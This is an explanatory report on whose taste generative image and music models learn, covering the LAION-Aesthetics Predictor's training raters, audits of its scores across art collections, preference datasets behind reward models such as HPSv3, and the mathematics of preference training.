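# Whose taste generative models learn, and how developers define good creative output

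## How a generative model acquires a standard of good work

Generative models are machine-learning systems that produce images, music or text from a short written request called a prompt. Developers first train them on very large collections of existing work, then adjust them so that people like the results. Both steps depend on some view of which results are good. Such a view is an aesthetic norm, a standard by which a group of people judges a work good, apt or well made. Other groups and artistic traditions may hold different norms. Creative alignment means training a model so that its output meets a chosen aesthetic norm. In *The Challenge of Value Alignment*, Gabriel and Ghazavi (2021) argue that no large-scale technology is value neutral, and they ask who has the right to decide which values go into AI systems. For pictures, songs and poems, that question is largely about taste.

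A model's default output is what it produces when the user has not specified a style. The request "a portrait of a woman" doesn't specify whether the portrait is a photograph or a painting, how old the woman is, where the light comes from, whether she smiles, how closely the frame crops her or whether her skin looks retouched, so the model has to fill in these details. *Hallucination as an Upper Bound* (2025) gives the example of a wedding cake that comes out tall, tiered and white every time, though the user asked for none of those things.

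A model's defaults can be very narrow. For *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, Balestri (2026) collected 3,200 images from Google's Gemini Flash 2.5 Image and OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5, using four prompts such as "a person, photorealistic". More than 96% of the people in them appeared white. Google's model produced more women than men, while OpenAI's produced more men. Balestri also had to correct the skin tone measurements for cinematic lighting, colour grading and make-up, which image generators often add without being asked.

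Models also fill in different details. Peng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Visual Idiosyncrasies in Text-to-Image Models*, gave the same prompts to four leading open image models and trained a classifier to name the source of each picture. The classifier was right every time on new prompts, while people choosing between two models were right about 63% of the time. Much of what identifies a model is fine texture that nobody would call taste, but some of it is closer to taste. From written descriptions of the backgrounds alone, a simple word-based classifier picked the right model up to 72% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. HiDream's backgrounds often had windows and brick, FLUX.2's were warm, HunyuanImage's were sunlit, and Qwen-Image's were dark and green.

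A request for "a love song" leaves the tempo, key, instruments, language and voice open. In *MADlibs*, Keating, Schaffer and colleagues (2026) tested three open music generators on instrumental music, using five ways of writing prompts, from an empty line to 10,000 different sentences. Each generator kept returning to its own range of tempos, keys and instruments. ACE-Step, for instance, seldom produced a synthesizer or an electric guitar, while the other two often did. On average, changing how the prompts were written changed the music at most half as much as changing the generator did. The prompts were random recombinations of musical vocabulary, so a musician with a clear aim might get more variety from the same systems.

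### Where a standard enters

Developers of image models begin by selecting training data. They start with billions of pictures and discard most of them, often using an aesthetic predictor, a model that scores each work on how much people would like it (the best known is the LAION-Aesthetics Predictor of 2022). *Lens* (2026) drops every image that scores below 3 on one such predictor, and *JoyAI-Image* (2026) raises the minimum score from 3.0 to 4.6 as training progresses.

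A generator learns what words mean from the captions attached to its training pictures, so users will struggle to request a style by name if no caption names it. *LLaDA-Image* (2026) instructs its captioning model to describe visual style along with the subject. *Nucleus-Image* (2026) keeps web captions that match their pictures well, rewrites those that match moderately well and replaces the rest, so a captioning model's vocabulary for styles partly displaces the words people used online.

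Fine-tuning then continues training on a much smaller, selected dataset. *SeFi-Image* (2026) used about 650,000 images, each with strong aesthetic quality, clear composition and a well-defined subject. A crowded or deliberately murky picture would not meet these criteria, whatever tradition its maker worked in.

Developers then train the model on preferences. Raters, the people whose scores or choices become training data, choose between two outputs for the same prompt, and the recorded choice is called a preference pair. In *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*, Ban, Hsu and colleagues (2026) used about five million such votes from Arena, a company whose public leaderboard ranks models by blind comparison.

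Another standard can enter when someone uses the finished model, because a language model may expand the prompt before it reaches the generator. Under FLUX.2's official instructions for this step, the language model should add textures, materials, lighting and surroundings while keeping the user's subject and intent. Ideogram 4's instructions are about 4,500 words long. *Data-Driven Analysis of Text-Conditioned AI-Generated Music* (2025) describes how the music service Suno similarly turns a short description into lyrics and style tags.

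Developers decide which version of a model to keep by collecting human votes or using a judge model, a language model that grades another model's output, often against written criteria. Ban and colleagues saved the model at five points in each training run and kept the version that Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash most often chose over the original, so the judge's preferences also shaped the result.

### The arithmetic of preference training

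Preference pairs are only a list of choices. To train a generator with them, developers usually first fit a reward model, which gives any output x a score r(x) for the prompt at hand. The link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical formula from 1952:

P(A chosen over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A)))

If A and B have equal scores, the predicted chance that a rater chooses A is one half. A lead of 1 for A makes it 73%, and a lead of 2 makes it 88%. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. Only the differences between scores matter, since adding ten to every score changes no prediction. A high score therefore means "chosen more often than the alternatives" and doesn't measure quality in absolute terms. The same scores apply to all raters, so where groups of raters disagree, the scores follow their pooled votes.

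Next, developers train the generator to produce outputs with high r, and they subtract a penalty for drifting away from the original model. *Alignment of Diffusion Model and Flow Matching for Text-to-Image Generation* (2026) states the aim for image models as the average reward minus β times the drift. The measure of drift is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero when two models give every output the same probability and grows as they part. The model that does best by this standard has a simple form, which *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) writes out:

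p_new(x) = p_old(x) × exp(r(x)/β) / Z

Here Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. If p* is the right-hand side, then for any candidate model p, the objective equals β log Z minus β times the divergence of p from p*. The first term does not depend on p. The divergence is zero when p equals p* and positive otherwise, so p* is the best model.

The score r determines which outputs become more likely, and β determines how close the trained model stays to the original. When β is small, even a slight difference in score can greatly change the output. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model answers "a portrait of a woman" with a soft, warm picture 60% of the time and a hard, grainy one 40% of the time, and that raters choose the warm one in 73% of comparisons, which corresponds to a score difference of 1. At β = 1, the trained model gives the warm picture 80% of the time.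 At β = 0.25, it does so 99% of the time, even though raters preferred the grainy one in 27% of comparisons.

Real training only approaches this endpoint. Ban and colleagues weighted the drift penalty at 0.0001 for FLUX.2 and 0.001 for Ideogram 4, but their training method differs from the textbook one, so those figures are not values of β.

Some developers skip the separate reward model. In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) rearranged the second formula to express the reward as β log(p_new(x)/p_old(x)) plus β log Z. When two outputs answer the same prompt, Z is the same for both and cancels in the Bradley-Terry formula, so the generator can learn directly from the preference pairs. These developers have no separate scoring model to examine and have to infer the learned taste by comparing the generator before and after training.

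### Defects, missed instructions and taste

A portrait of a woman with a sixth finger has a technical defect, and nearly every viewer will call it a mistake unless the user asked for one. A picture with one dog when the prompt asked for two fails to follow the prompt, which anyone can check by counting. Whether the light should be warm or harsh is an aesthetic judgement, and people who see the picture equally well and want the same subject can still disagree about it.

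A checklist can test whether an image follows instructions. Ban and colleagues had a language model break 10,000 prompts into about 182,000 yes-or-no questions, and a second model answered them for each image. For a channel logo, the questions included whether the logo was round and whether the channel's name was clearly visible, but no such list can determine whether the logo is attractive.

One score often mixes all of this because a rater makes one choice and nobody records the reason. Raters for *HPSv3* (Ma, Shui and colleagues, 2025), a widely used image reward model, were instructed to weigh detail, text, artistry, aesthetics and other dimensions together and pick the image they preferred. A vote against a mangled hand and a vote against harsh lighting look identical in such data. Written criteria can also combine flaws with matters of taste. The judge that Ban and colleagues used had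 a single heading for technical quality, aesthetic quality, realism, coherence and freedom from artifacts, so an expressionist portrait may lose marks for not being realistic. *PortraitGen* (2026) lists distorted anatomy and oily skin together as flaws that its training reduces. That makes some sense for a system that produces photorealistic portraits, but a photographer may want skin to look shiny.

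Even a simple defect filter can favor some styles over others. The *Lens* pipeline removes blurry, underexposed and overexposed images, presumably including photographs that are blurry or dark on purpose.

Developers can judge an image's looks separately from its faults and its match to the prompt. *Fine-T2I* (2026), an open dataset for fine-tuning, used an aesthetic predictor for looks and a separate vision-language model to check for mismatches with the prompt and common faults. Its developers had found that preference scores, including HPSv3's, often missed these mismatches and faults. Together, the filtering steps removed about 70% of the image-text pairs.

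Ban and colleagues trained FLUX.2 on the mixed score alone. The score of its images kept rising, but their actual quality levelled off and then fell. The images gained generic decoration and sometimes lost things the user had asked for. The judge model preferred this version to the original in only 51% of comparisons. Training only on the checklist did worse, at 37%, and washed out detail. Training on a combination of the preference score, the checklist and a penalty for unrequested additions reached 64%.

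That penalty had to apply only to restrictive prompts, such as one for a spaceship with "no background", and not to short ones like "cat in red moccasins", which invite embellishment. Two of the researchers sorted 400 prompts by hand into strict, neutral and open, and agreed with the automatic classifier on 78% of them. So deciding whether an extra vase of flowers is a failure to follow the prompt or a welcome addition also takes some judgement.

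Learned taste can also override an instruction. When one prompt asked for the storybook style of the Swedish illustrator Elsa Beskow, the original FLUX.2 kept to that style, but the version with preference training drifted towards photorealism. To counter this, the researchers added a detector that compares each new image with one from the original model and cancels any positive preference reward when it finds such a drift.

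### What a model cannot do and what it does not do by default

A model that answers every request for a portrait with a warm photograph may still make a good woodcut when a user asks for one. Another model may have seen too few woodcuts to make one. A user who never asks for a woodcut can't tell the two models apart, but they need different remedies. A more precise prompt or different preference data may change the first model's default, while the second model usually needs more examples. *Mage-Flow* (2026) reports that web data was sparse in under-represented styles, among other gaps, and describes adding material to fill them. Preference training alone offers little help with missing styles because the formula multiplies the original probability, so a style with zero probability remains at zero.

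Asking explicitly is an imperfect test, because a request can also fail when the user does not find the right words. In *What's Producible May Not Be Reachable*, Vafa, Bentley and colleagues (2025) split a user's shortfall into two parts. The producibility gap separates the best conceivable result from the best the model can make, and the steerability gap separates the best the model can make from what the user gets. To isolate steerability, they showed people an image that a model had produced and gave them five attempts to reproduce it with the same model. Across ten image models and 554 target images, other people rated 60% of the attempts unsatisfactory. The fifth attempt came closer than the first only 62% of the time, where 50% would mean no progress. All ten models date from 2024 or earlier, so newer ones may be easier to steer.

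A model's strong default can persist even when the prompt clearly asks for something else. For *IMPLICIT-Bench*, Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026) wrote three prompts for each of 1,831 scenes: one neutral, one asking for a social stereotype and one asking for its opposite. In the scenes where Qwen-Image's neutral pictures always showed the stereotype, the model produced the stereotype 97% of the time when asked for it, and the opposite 54% of the time when asked for that. The stereotype still appeared in 31% of the images meant to show the opposite. When the prompt asked for a woman mover helping with relocation, every image the researchers sampled showed a man. These rates do not carry over to woodcuts or song forms, because the researchers deliberately chose scenes with a stereotyped default and mostly tested attributes of people rather than artistic styles. The design does carry over, since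 it compares what a model produces unasked with what it produces when asked for its default or the opposite.

*Bias beyond Borders* (2025) reports that when the music generator Suno produced opera and ghazal, a form of sung poetry, the results were closer to real pop than to reference recordings of the requested genre. It is unclear whether Suno never learned the ghazal well or learned it but needs a different prompt. Repeated attempts by someone who knows the form could show that Suno can make one, but if they all failed, the question would remain open.

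## The LAION-Aesthetics Predictor and the images it let through

LAION is a German non-profit that Christoph Schuhmann, a high-school teacher, founded in 2021 to publish open datasets. Its best-known dataset, LAION-5B, pairs about 5.86 billion pictures on the web with the text that website owners attached to them. Many of these pictures are shop listings and presentation slides, so LAION also built the LAION-Aesthetics Predictor, a small model that picks out the attractive ones. LAION published the model, most of its training data and an account of how it was made, so outsiders can trace its standard of attractiveness back to the people who supplied it.

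### From a picture to a score

The predictor relies on CLIP, an OpenAI model trained on images and their captions. CLIP turns any image into a list of 768 numbers called an embedding. Images with similar subjects and styles get similar embeddings, so two paintings of a rainy Paris street end up close together, far from a photograph of a helmet.

A small network then turns the 768 numbers into one score. IQA-PyTorch's *Source code for pyiqa.archs.laion_aes_arch*, a public copy of the predictor, has five layers, each of which multiplies its input by learned weights and adds a constant. Most networks have a non-linear step between layers, but this one has none. Two such layers in a row do the work of one, because

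W₂(W₁e + b₁) + b₂ = (W₂W₁)e + (W₂b₁ + b₂)

and the same is true of five. The whole network therefore reduces to a weighted sum of the numbers in the embedding:

score = w₁e₁ + w₂e₂ + … + w₇₆₈e₇₆₈ + b

The predictor applies the same weights to every picture, so it cannot score woodcuts by one standard and photographs by another. If a change in the embedding adds half a point to a landscape's score, the same change adds half a point to the score of a woodcut or an abstract painting.

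*LAION-Aesthetics* (Schuhmann, 2022) describes training the network to predict the rating out of ten that people gave a picture when asked how much they liked it. LAION then scored the 2.37 billion LAION-5B images with English captions and released subsets with different minimum scores. About 600 million images, roughly one in four, scored 5 or higher. Only 12 million scored 6 or higher, so raising the minimum from 5 to 6 removes 98% of the images in the larger subset. 625,000 images, about one in 3,800 of those scored, reached 6.5 or higher.

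LAION set its thresholds by looking at samples. On the page for an earlier version of the predictor, LAION judged that all images scoring above 5 were aesthetically good and that those scoring below 5 were of limited use for training image generators.

Schuhmann gave the data to the team behind Stable Diffusion, one of the first widely used open image generators, and they used the images scoring 5 or higher to train version 1. The model card, Hugging Face's *Stable Diffusion*, shows that this threshold was applied only partway through training. The first checkpoint, or saved version, trained for 431,000 steps on LAION images with no minimum aesthetic score. The second continued from there for 515,000 steps on images scoring above 5. Stable Diffusion had already trained on many low-scoring images when the filtering began, so the filter probably changed its default output more than the range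 of images it could make.

### The people who supplied the ratings

In *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment*, Taylor, Agnew and colleagues (2026) reconstructed how Schuhmann made the predictor. They worked from code repositories, a blog post and an unlisted YouTube video they found through LAION's chat server. They counted 428,632 training images from three datasets.

About 60% of the images, 255,530 photographs, came from Aesthetic Visual Analysis (AVA), a dataset that Murray, Marchesotti and Perronnin (2012) collected from dpchallenge.com, an English-language website. Photographers there enter themed contests and vote on each other's work, and each photograph had about 210 votes on average. For *Models All The Way Down*, Buschek and Thorp looked up the site's 50 most active reviewers. Of the 41 who gave a location, 95% were in the United States, Canada or Europe, and most of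 the 50 appeared to be middle-aged hobbyists from small American cities.

Another 34% (146,372 images) came from Simulacra Aesthetic Captions (SAC), a collection of AI-generated pictures. John David Pressman, then a researcher at Stability AI, ran a bot that let volunteers in online AI-art communities generate and rate pictures. Biderman reports in *Simulacra Aesthetic Captions* that the dataset holds more than 176,000 ratings. Taylor and colleagues found that 294 people supplied them and that the 50 most active gave 87.4%, or about 3,000 ratings each. Pressman warns in his notes that the raters were mostly Western AI developers and enthusiasts, whose taste would lean towards fantasy and the "nerdy".

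The last 6% came from LAION-Logos, a set of 26,730 images that 18 volunteers rated. LAION collected it to improve the scoring of images that contain text.

Caldas Vianna argues in *Visual Artificial Intelligence's Matter of Taste* that ratings like these pass on the taste of people with computers, internet access and an interest in AI art. That description fits SAC well but AVA less so, because AVA's voters were judging photography contests between 2002 and 2012, long before people could generate usable pictures from prompts.

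It's also uncertain how much the raters' location matters. In *Aesthetics in Visual Training Datasets*, Offerman (2023) asked crowdworkers to rate pictures of buildings and found no effect of the crowdworkers' region on their ratings. But the samples were small, and people who agree about buildings may still disagree about portraits or religious art. Offerman also found that the predictor's scores only partly matched the crowdworkers' ratings, with the largest gaps at the extremes.

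### What Schuhmann chose and what averaging removed

The predictor learned from each picture's average rating. For a typical AVA photograph, that was the average of about 200 votes, but most pictures in SAC and LAION-Logos had only one rating. Schuhmann included each dataset once and didn't give extra weight to pictures with more votes, so one AI enthusiast's rating could count as much as the average rating from 200 photographers.

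In the video, Schuhmann explains that this mix of datasets best suited his subjective taste. He also chose the linear version of the network because he liked the pictures it ranked highest in LAION-5B, although versions with non-linear steps predicted the ratings slightly more accurately. All the candidates had learned from other people's ratings and their errors differed only slightly, so his taste only settled the choice between similar models. Taylor and colleagues therefore overstate his part when they conclude that he designed the predictor to the taste of one white, Western man.

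Averaging also hid disagreement. A photograph averages 5.5 if half the voters give it a 5 and half a 6, but also if half give it a 3 and half an 8. Murray and colleagues kept every vote in AVA so that researchers could tell such cases apart. One entry in a contest called "Faceless" averaged 5.46 with a variance of 5.27, so votes typically fell about 2.3 points from the average. The comments suggested that many voters found it funny and others may have found it rude. Among photographs with similar averages, those that divided voters were more often unconventional in subject or technique. The predictor learned only the average, so it could not learn that some people strongly liked a picture that others disliked.

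The AVA scores also depended on the theme of the contest. Entries for "Despair" averaged 4.79, those for "Fear" 4.80 and those for "Pain" 4.82, all among the lowest of the 963 themes. These averages are just below 5, the threshold for Stable Diffusion's training images. Photographers in these contests were trying to convey an unpleasant emotion, and a frightening picture may have been what the contest called for. The predictor wasn't given the theme, so it could learn to score frightening pictures lower.

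### Women, street scenes and oil paintings

Taylor and colleagues tested the predictor on three large image collections. They mostly compared pictures scoring above and below 6.5, a common cut-off for "high-quality" images in computer vision research. The first collection was the LAION-Aesthetics Dataset, about 1.2 billion images with scores of at least 4.5.

For this dataset, they measured which words appear unusually often in the captions of high-scoring images. Their measure, pointwise mutual information (PMI), compares how often a word appears among the selected images with how often it appears overall:

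PMI = log [ P(word in caption, given a score of at least 6.5) / P(word in caption) ]

If a word appears in 1% of all captions and 2% of captions of high-scoring images, the ratio is 2 and the PMI is positive. The PMI is zero if the word is equally common in both groups, and negative if it's rarer in captions of high-scoring images.

"Woman" and "women" had the highest PMI of the identity terms tested and appeared in 15,706 high-scoring captions. Words for men and for LGBTQ+ people had negative PMI. "Gay" appeared in 102 high-scoring captions and "transgender" in nine. Captions that mentioned Christians, Hindus or Buddhists were over-represented, while those that mentioned Jews or Muslims were under-represented. Terms for Asian and African people had higher PMI than those for Europeans, though Taylor and colleagues point out that captions often don't mention when people are white.

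Captions are an indirect guide to what the predictor responds to because they come from text that website owners attach to images, often with search engines in mind, as Buschek and Thorp explain. The predictor may score women higher than men in otherwise similar pictures, or women may appear more often in the kinds of pictures it scores highly, such as posed portraits. Comparing its scores for matched portraits of men and women would help distinguish between these explanations.

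The second test used WikiArt, a collection of 81,444 mostly Western artworks, largely from the mid-1800s to the mid-1900s. Cityscapes had a median score of 5.97, portraits 5.90 and landscapes 5.87. Together these genres made up 39% of the collection but 73% of the works scoring at least 6.5. None of the 4,968 abstract paintings scored 6 or higher. Among styles, Impressionism, Realism and Romanticism ranked near the top, while Cubism, Pop Art and Abstract Expressionism scored much lower.

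Scores differed even more between individual artists. The predictor gave scores of at least 6.5 to 376 of the 384 pictures by Edouard Cortès and Antoine Blanchard, who painted Paris streets. It gave scores that high to one of Pablo Picasso's 762 pictures and to none by Salvador Dalí or Andy Warhol.

Taylor and colleagues call this pattern of scores an "algorithmic gaze". The term builds on the argument that Western art has long addressed a white, heterosexual, male viewer. They describe the predictor's gaze as male because of the captions, realist because of WikiArt and imperial because of its scores for non-Western art. The evidence for the male gaze is mixed. Nude paintings, which are central to that argument, had a median score of only 5.45, and just three of the 1,923 reached 6.5.

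The evidence for a realist gaze is stronger, although Taylor and colleagues overstate it when they suggest that the predictor mostly measures photorealism. Impressionist paintings scored as well as Realist ones. Dalí, who painted melting clocks in precise, lifelike detail, had a lower median score than Picasso. At the Metropolitan Museum of Art in New York, photographs had a median of 5.40 and European paintings 5.73, although old and faded prints may have lowered the figure for photographs. *HPSv3* reports that the open-source aesthetic model strongly favoured oil paintings. Baidu's *ERNIE-Image Technical Report* (2026) adds that the model tends to give AI-generated pictures disproportionately high scores. Together, these findings suggest that the predictor favours recognisable scenes with a conventional, polished finish, whether painted or photographed.

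Xu (2026), in *Fidelity Preference, Not Demographic Preference*, ran a more controlled test, lightening or darkening only the skin in photographs of 210 real faces. On average, the predictor scored the original photographs higher than either altered version. Changing the lightness of everything except the skin lowered scores by a similar amount, so the predictor seems to penalize the alteration rather than a particular skin tone. Xu treats this as support for the photorealism reading, but it supports that reading only loosely, because a penalty for alteration doesn't explain why unaltered abstract paintings also score low. Xu also notes that the experiment cannot test the findings about art from different cultures.

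### Western art or flat, realistic pictures

The third collection was 249,351 images of works in the Metropolitan Museum. Only 177 of them scored at least 6.5. These were 72 oil paintings, 60 Japanese woodblock prints, 26 watercolours, 15 photographs, two drawings, one tempera painting and one piece of stained glass. The table shows a selection of the museum's departments.

| Department | Images | Median score | At least 6 | At least 6.5 |
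|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| European Paintings | 2,289 | 5.73 | 483 | 35 |
| Photographs | 6,685 | 5.40 | 548 | 15 |
| Drawings and Prints | 60,889 | 5.06 | 435 | 13 |
| Asian Art | 30,597 | 4.93 | 1,240 | 60 |
| The American Wing | 12,292 | 4.86 | 474 | 49 |
| Arms and Armor | 7,260 | 4.82 | 2 | 0 |
| European Sculpture and Decorative Arts | 37,709 | 4.72 | 12 | 1 |
| Africa, the Ancient Americas and Oceania | 6,191 | 4.71 | 0 | 0 |
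| Medieval Art | 6,887 | 4.70 | 1 | 0 |
| Egyptian Art | 13,269 | 4.65 | 3 | 0 |
| Islamic Art | 13,054 | 4.56 | 15 | 0 |
| Greek and Roman Art | 30,011 | 4.29 | 7 | 0 |

Taylor and colleagues see an "imperial gaze" in these results, using the scholar E. Ann Kaplan's term for judging art by white, Western tastes. They note that no African, Oceanian, Native American, Islamic, Egyptian or West Asian work reached 6.5. But no Greek or Roman work did either, and the Greek and Roman department had the lowest median, although Western art history has treated classical sculpture as a model for centuries. European sculpture and decorative arts scored almost exactly the same as the art of Africa, the ancient Americas and Oceania.

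The low-scoring departments mostly hold objects such as pots, statues, coins and helmets, so the predictor was scoring photographs of objects rather than pictures an artist had composed. Taylor and colleagues acknowledge that a preference for flat, figurative art may explain part of the pattern.

The Japanese prints are also evidence that the predictor doesn't simply prefer Western art. Asian Art had more works above 6 than any other department, even though it holds many objects as well as pictures. About 4% of its images reached that score, compared with 0.7% in Drawings and Prints. Katsushika Hokusai and Utagawa Hiroshige, both famous for their landscapes, account for 55 of the museum's 177 top-scoring images, so the highest Japanese scores reflect these two artists more than Japanese art in general.

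Taylor and colleagues suggest that Japanese art may score well because Western artists have long been fascinated by "eastern" aesthetics. That may be true, but if both low and high scores for non-Western art count as evidence of an imperial gaze, the museum's results cannot be evidence against it.

A fairer test would estimate the effect of region while holding medium, subject, degree of realism and style of photography fixed. Researchers could compare Chinese and European ink landscapes, Mughal and English portrait miniatures, or Greek, Chinese and West African pots photographed against the same plain background. If European works still scored higher, that would be evidence of a regional bias. If the gap disappeared, the predictor's higher scores for flat, realistic pictures would explain the museum results. The museum's records already list medium and culture, so researchers could begin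 with the existing scores.

The gap might not disappear. *Cross-Cultural Expert-Level Art Critique Evaluation with Vision-Language Models* (2026) made a comparison of this kind using AI-written critiques of Chinese and Western art. The critiques of Western art scored higher, and the gap grew when the comparison included only landscapes. Those scores were for written criticism, so they show how such a control works but are not evidence about LAION's predictor.

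A preference for realism could still put some traditions at a disadvantage, even if region had no effect of its own. A Chinese ink painter may leave most of the paper empty, and a Persian miniaturist may ignore linear perspective, because their traditions value those choices. Ratings from more countries might correct a regional bias, but they would do less to correct a preference for realism if the new raters were also judging mostly realistic photographs.

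The audit's results also depend on the threshold. A cut-off of 6.5 excludes every abstract painting in WikiArt, but the cut-off of 5 used for Stable Diffusion would keep nearly half of them, because their median score is 4.94. At 5, more than half of the museum's European paintings would also pass, but fewer than half of the works in Asian Art and the departments made up largely of objects. The audit's starkest figures therefore apply to the images the predictor ranks highest, not to the much larger set that Stable Diffusion learned from.

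### The predictor's role in current models

Some developers still use the predictor to select training data. Aubin, Quintana and colleagues (2026) built *MONET*, an open dataset of 103.8 million images for training image generators. They started with about 2.8 billion images from LAION and a similar collection called COYO, then removed small images and those with an aesthetic score below 5, which left about 91 million, or 3%. They trained an image generator entirely on the finished dataset. MONET also includes about 14 million pictures from three other image generators, so it may reflect some of those models' taste as well.

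Other developers have replaced the predictor. *HPSv3* trained a similar model on 20,000 images, each rated by at least nine people, to correct the preference for oil paintings. Baidu built its own scorer after asking people which of two pictures looked more pleasing. The company sorts images into 10,000 categories and samples high-scoring ones more often within each category, so a woodcut can compete with other woodcuts instead of with sunsets. But categories with better average scores still get a larger share of the training data. Krea, an image company, refuses to use such scores to select training images.

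*LACON* (2026) describes filtering before training as the prevailing approach. Its developers instead keep the low-scoring images and give the model each image's score as a label during training. A rough or abstract picture stays in the training data, although the model may still learn from the label that the picture is bad.

Researchers also use the predictor to test finished models. Taylor and colleagues cite some who measured the quality of generated images by the share that scored above 6.5. A model that made excellent Cubist pictures would probably do badly on that test.

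For most leading commercial models, nobody outside the company knows whether the predictor played any part. Even Stability AI, which was open about the data behind early versions of Stable Diffusion, did not name the filter it used for its 2024 model Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large. It described the training data only as varied, including synthetic data and "filtered publicly available data".

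## Who rated the images that train reward models

The LAION predictor scores a picture without using the prompt. Reward models for image generators usually use both, and they are trained on people's comparisons of several pictures made for the same prompt. Four public collections of such comparisons supplied training data for some of the most widely used reward models. *Pick-a-Pic* (Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues, 2023) recorded the choices of people who were generating pictures for their own use. *ImageReward* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) used raters hired through a data annotation company. *Human Preference Score v2* (Wu, Hao and colleagues, 2023) introduced HPDv2, a dataset that 57 contractors were hired to build. Its successor, HPDv3, supplies the largest share of the training data for the reward model HPSv3.

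| Dataset | Comparisons | Raters | Opinions per comparison | Details given about raters |
|---|---:|---|---|---|
| Pick-a-Pic | 968,965 | 6,394 users of a web app | One, with ties allowed | Anonymous user numbers only |
| ImageReward | 136,892 | Raters from an annotation company | One ranking, checked by an inspector | Mostly college-educated |
| HPDv2 | 798,090 | 57 contractors | One for training, ten for testing | Gender, age, education, employment |
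| HPDv3 | 1.17 million | People who passed a test set by artists, plus Midjourney users | 9 to 19, or one for Midjourney | Gender, age, some occupations |

HPDv2 and HPDv3 break down their raters but not by nationality, and neither Pick-a-Pic nor ImageReward mentions nationality in describing recruitment. Pick-a-Pic comes from Tel Aviv University and Stability AI, and the other three come largely from institutions in Beijing, Hong Kong and Shanghai. These affiliations don't show where the raters lived, so outsiders can't tell how much any one country shaped the standard in these datasets.

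Other researchers do record raters' nationality. *On the Role of Individual Differences in Current Approaches* (Chen, Strafforello and colleagues, 2025) uses LAPIS, a collection of 11,723 artworks whose raters came from 44 countries.

### What the raters saw and did

Pick-a-Pic's users wrote a prompt, saw two pictures, and picked one or declared a tie. The app kept replacing the losing picture with a new one until the user changed the prompt. Kirstain and colleagues found these users through Twitter, Facebook, Discord and Reddit, and banned accounts that generated explicit content or judged implausibly fast.

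Outsiders can only guess what the users had hoped to see. Kirstain et al. had their own friends and colleagues predict the users' choices, and the predictions scored 68.0%. Random guesses scored 56.8% rather than 50% because the measure gives half marks for some ties. PickScore, the reward model that Kirstain et al. trained on the dataset, reached 70.5%, while the LAION predictor did no better than random guessing.

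Some prompts also count for much more than others. Wu and colleagues found that 4.7% of Pick-a-Pic's distinct prompts accounted for 34.9% of its comparisons. PickScore's developers offset this by giving each comparison less weight the more often its prompt appeared. *FestDPO* (2026) still uses Pick-a-Pic, in a later release with 851,293 pairs.

ImageReward's raters judged pictures that other people had requested. For each prompt, they scored four to nine pictures on match with the prompt, fidelity (roughly, freedom from distortion) and harmlessness. They then ranked the pictures by preference, following written instructions for settling conflicts between these criteria.

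Xu and colleagues were open about aiming for mainstream taste. Their list of common faults in generated images includes departures from "average or mainstream human preference for aesthetic styles". By that standard, an unpopular style is a fault, just as a malformed hand is. But their raters often disagreed. Two raters made the same choice in 65.3% of comparisons, and two researchers in 71.2%. The researchers tested the finished reward model on choices made by raters who agreed with them more often, so the model's 65% accuracy partly measures how well it matches the researchers' taste.

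For HPDv2, Wu and colleagues had applicants rank 300 groups of pictures, then hired 61% of the applicants. Applicants whose rankings differed from the checkers' could still get the job if they explained their decisions well, which left some room for unusual taste. Of the 57 people on the final team, 50 had been to college or university and 50 were about 35 or younger. The paper describes them as average people without special training in art, although one of its tables lists them as experts.

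Wu and colleagues also had ChatGPT remove many style words from the prompts. About 15% of the prompts in their source named the fantasy illustrator Greg Rutkowski, and 28.5% named ArtStation, a portfolio site for digital artists. Generators that had never learned those names would have been at a disadvantage. One user had asked for the goddess Isis as a Renaissance oil painting, among other styles, and the cleaned prompt asked only for a regal depiction of her. A rater comparing a painting of Isis with a photorealistic picture of her therefore had to rely on personal taste. Some cleaned prompts still named a medium, but many HPDv2 choices record what people like when nobody has asked for a style. These preferences are the most likely to shape a generator's default output.

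Agreement among HPDv2's raters depended heavily on which generators they were comparing. They agreed 65% of the time when choosing between two versions of Stable Diffusion, and 93% of the time when choosing between the newer version and GLIDE, an older, weaker model. High agreement in a preference dataset is therefore weak evidence that the raters share a taste, because one picture in each pair may have been plainly worse.

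### How HPSv3 combines its sources

*HPSv3* lists 1.522 million training pairs. About 652,000 come from new HPDv3 comparisons, 350,000 from Pick-a-Pic, 250,000 from HPDv2, 150,000 from Midjourney users and 120,000 from ImageReward.

HPSv3's developers describe only the annotators who made the new comparisons, which are about 43% of the total. Of these annotators, 56% were women and 88.95% were aged 18 to 40. They included students, freelancers, artists, teachers and engineers. The developers present this profile as an advantage because such people know current trends, and say the annotations capture the "preferences of fashion-conscious consumers". Capturing those preferences is a reasonable aim for advertising images, but it is narrower than the "wide-spectrum human preference" in the paper's title.

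The Midjourney pairs have a different limit, because each comes from a user who chose one of four Midjourney pictures. The choice shows which of the four the user liked best, but not whether the user would have preferred another company's style.

HPDv3 also contains 57,759 real photographs, which the developers included to represent the upper end of image quality. They used their own retrained aesthetic predictor to pick the top tenth of photographs in each category, so generated images were compared with photographs that already matched one model's learned taste.

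*HPSv3* describes a test that annotators had to pass before joining. Each applicant judged 20 pairs drawn at random from 600 that 20 professional artists had already judged, and had to match the artists' verdict on at least 16. The test probably screened out careless applicants, but it also screened out careful ones whose taste differed from the artists'. Someone who agrees with the artists on 70% of pairs would have about a 24% chance of passing, and someone who agrees on 60% would have about a 5% chance. The artists themselves reached 80% "convergence". If that means a typical artist sided with the majority 80% of the time, an artist taking the test would have had a 37% chance of failing.

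Between 9 and 19 annotators then judged each pair, and the developers trained on pairs with a confidence of at least 0.95. Confidence can differ from the share of matching votes. In one example about spotting synthetic images, eight matching answers out of nine give a confidence of 0.98. The developers report average agreement of 76.5% for HPDv3 and 59.9% for HPDv2. They must be measuring agreement differently from Wu and colleagues, whose figures for HPDv2 are at least 61.6% for every pair of image sources.

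HPSv3 also has a way to express doubt. Most reward models give each picture a single score, whereas HPSv3 predicts a bell curve with a mean μ and a spread σ. It then averages the Bradley-Terry probability over the two curves:

P(A chosen over B) = average of 1 / (1 + exp(r_B − r_A)), with r_A drawn from N(μ_A, σ_A) and r_B from N(μ_B, σ_B)

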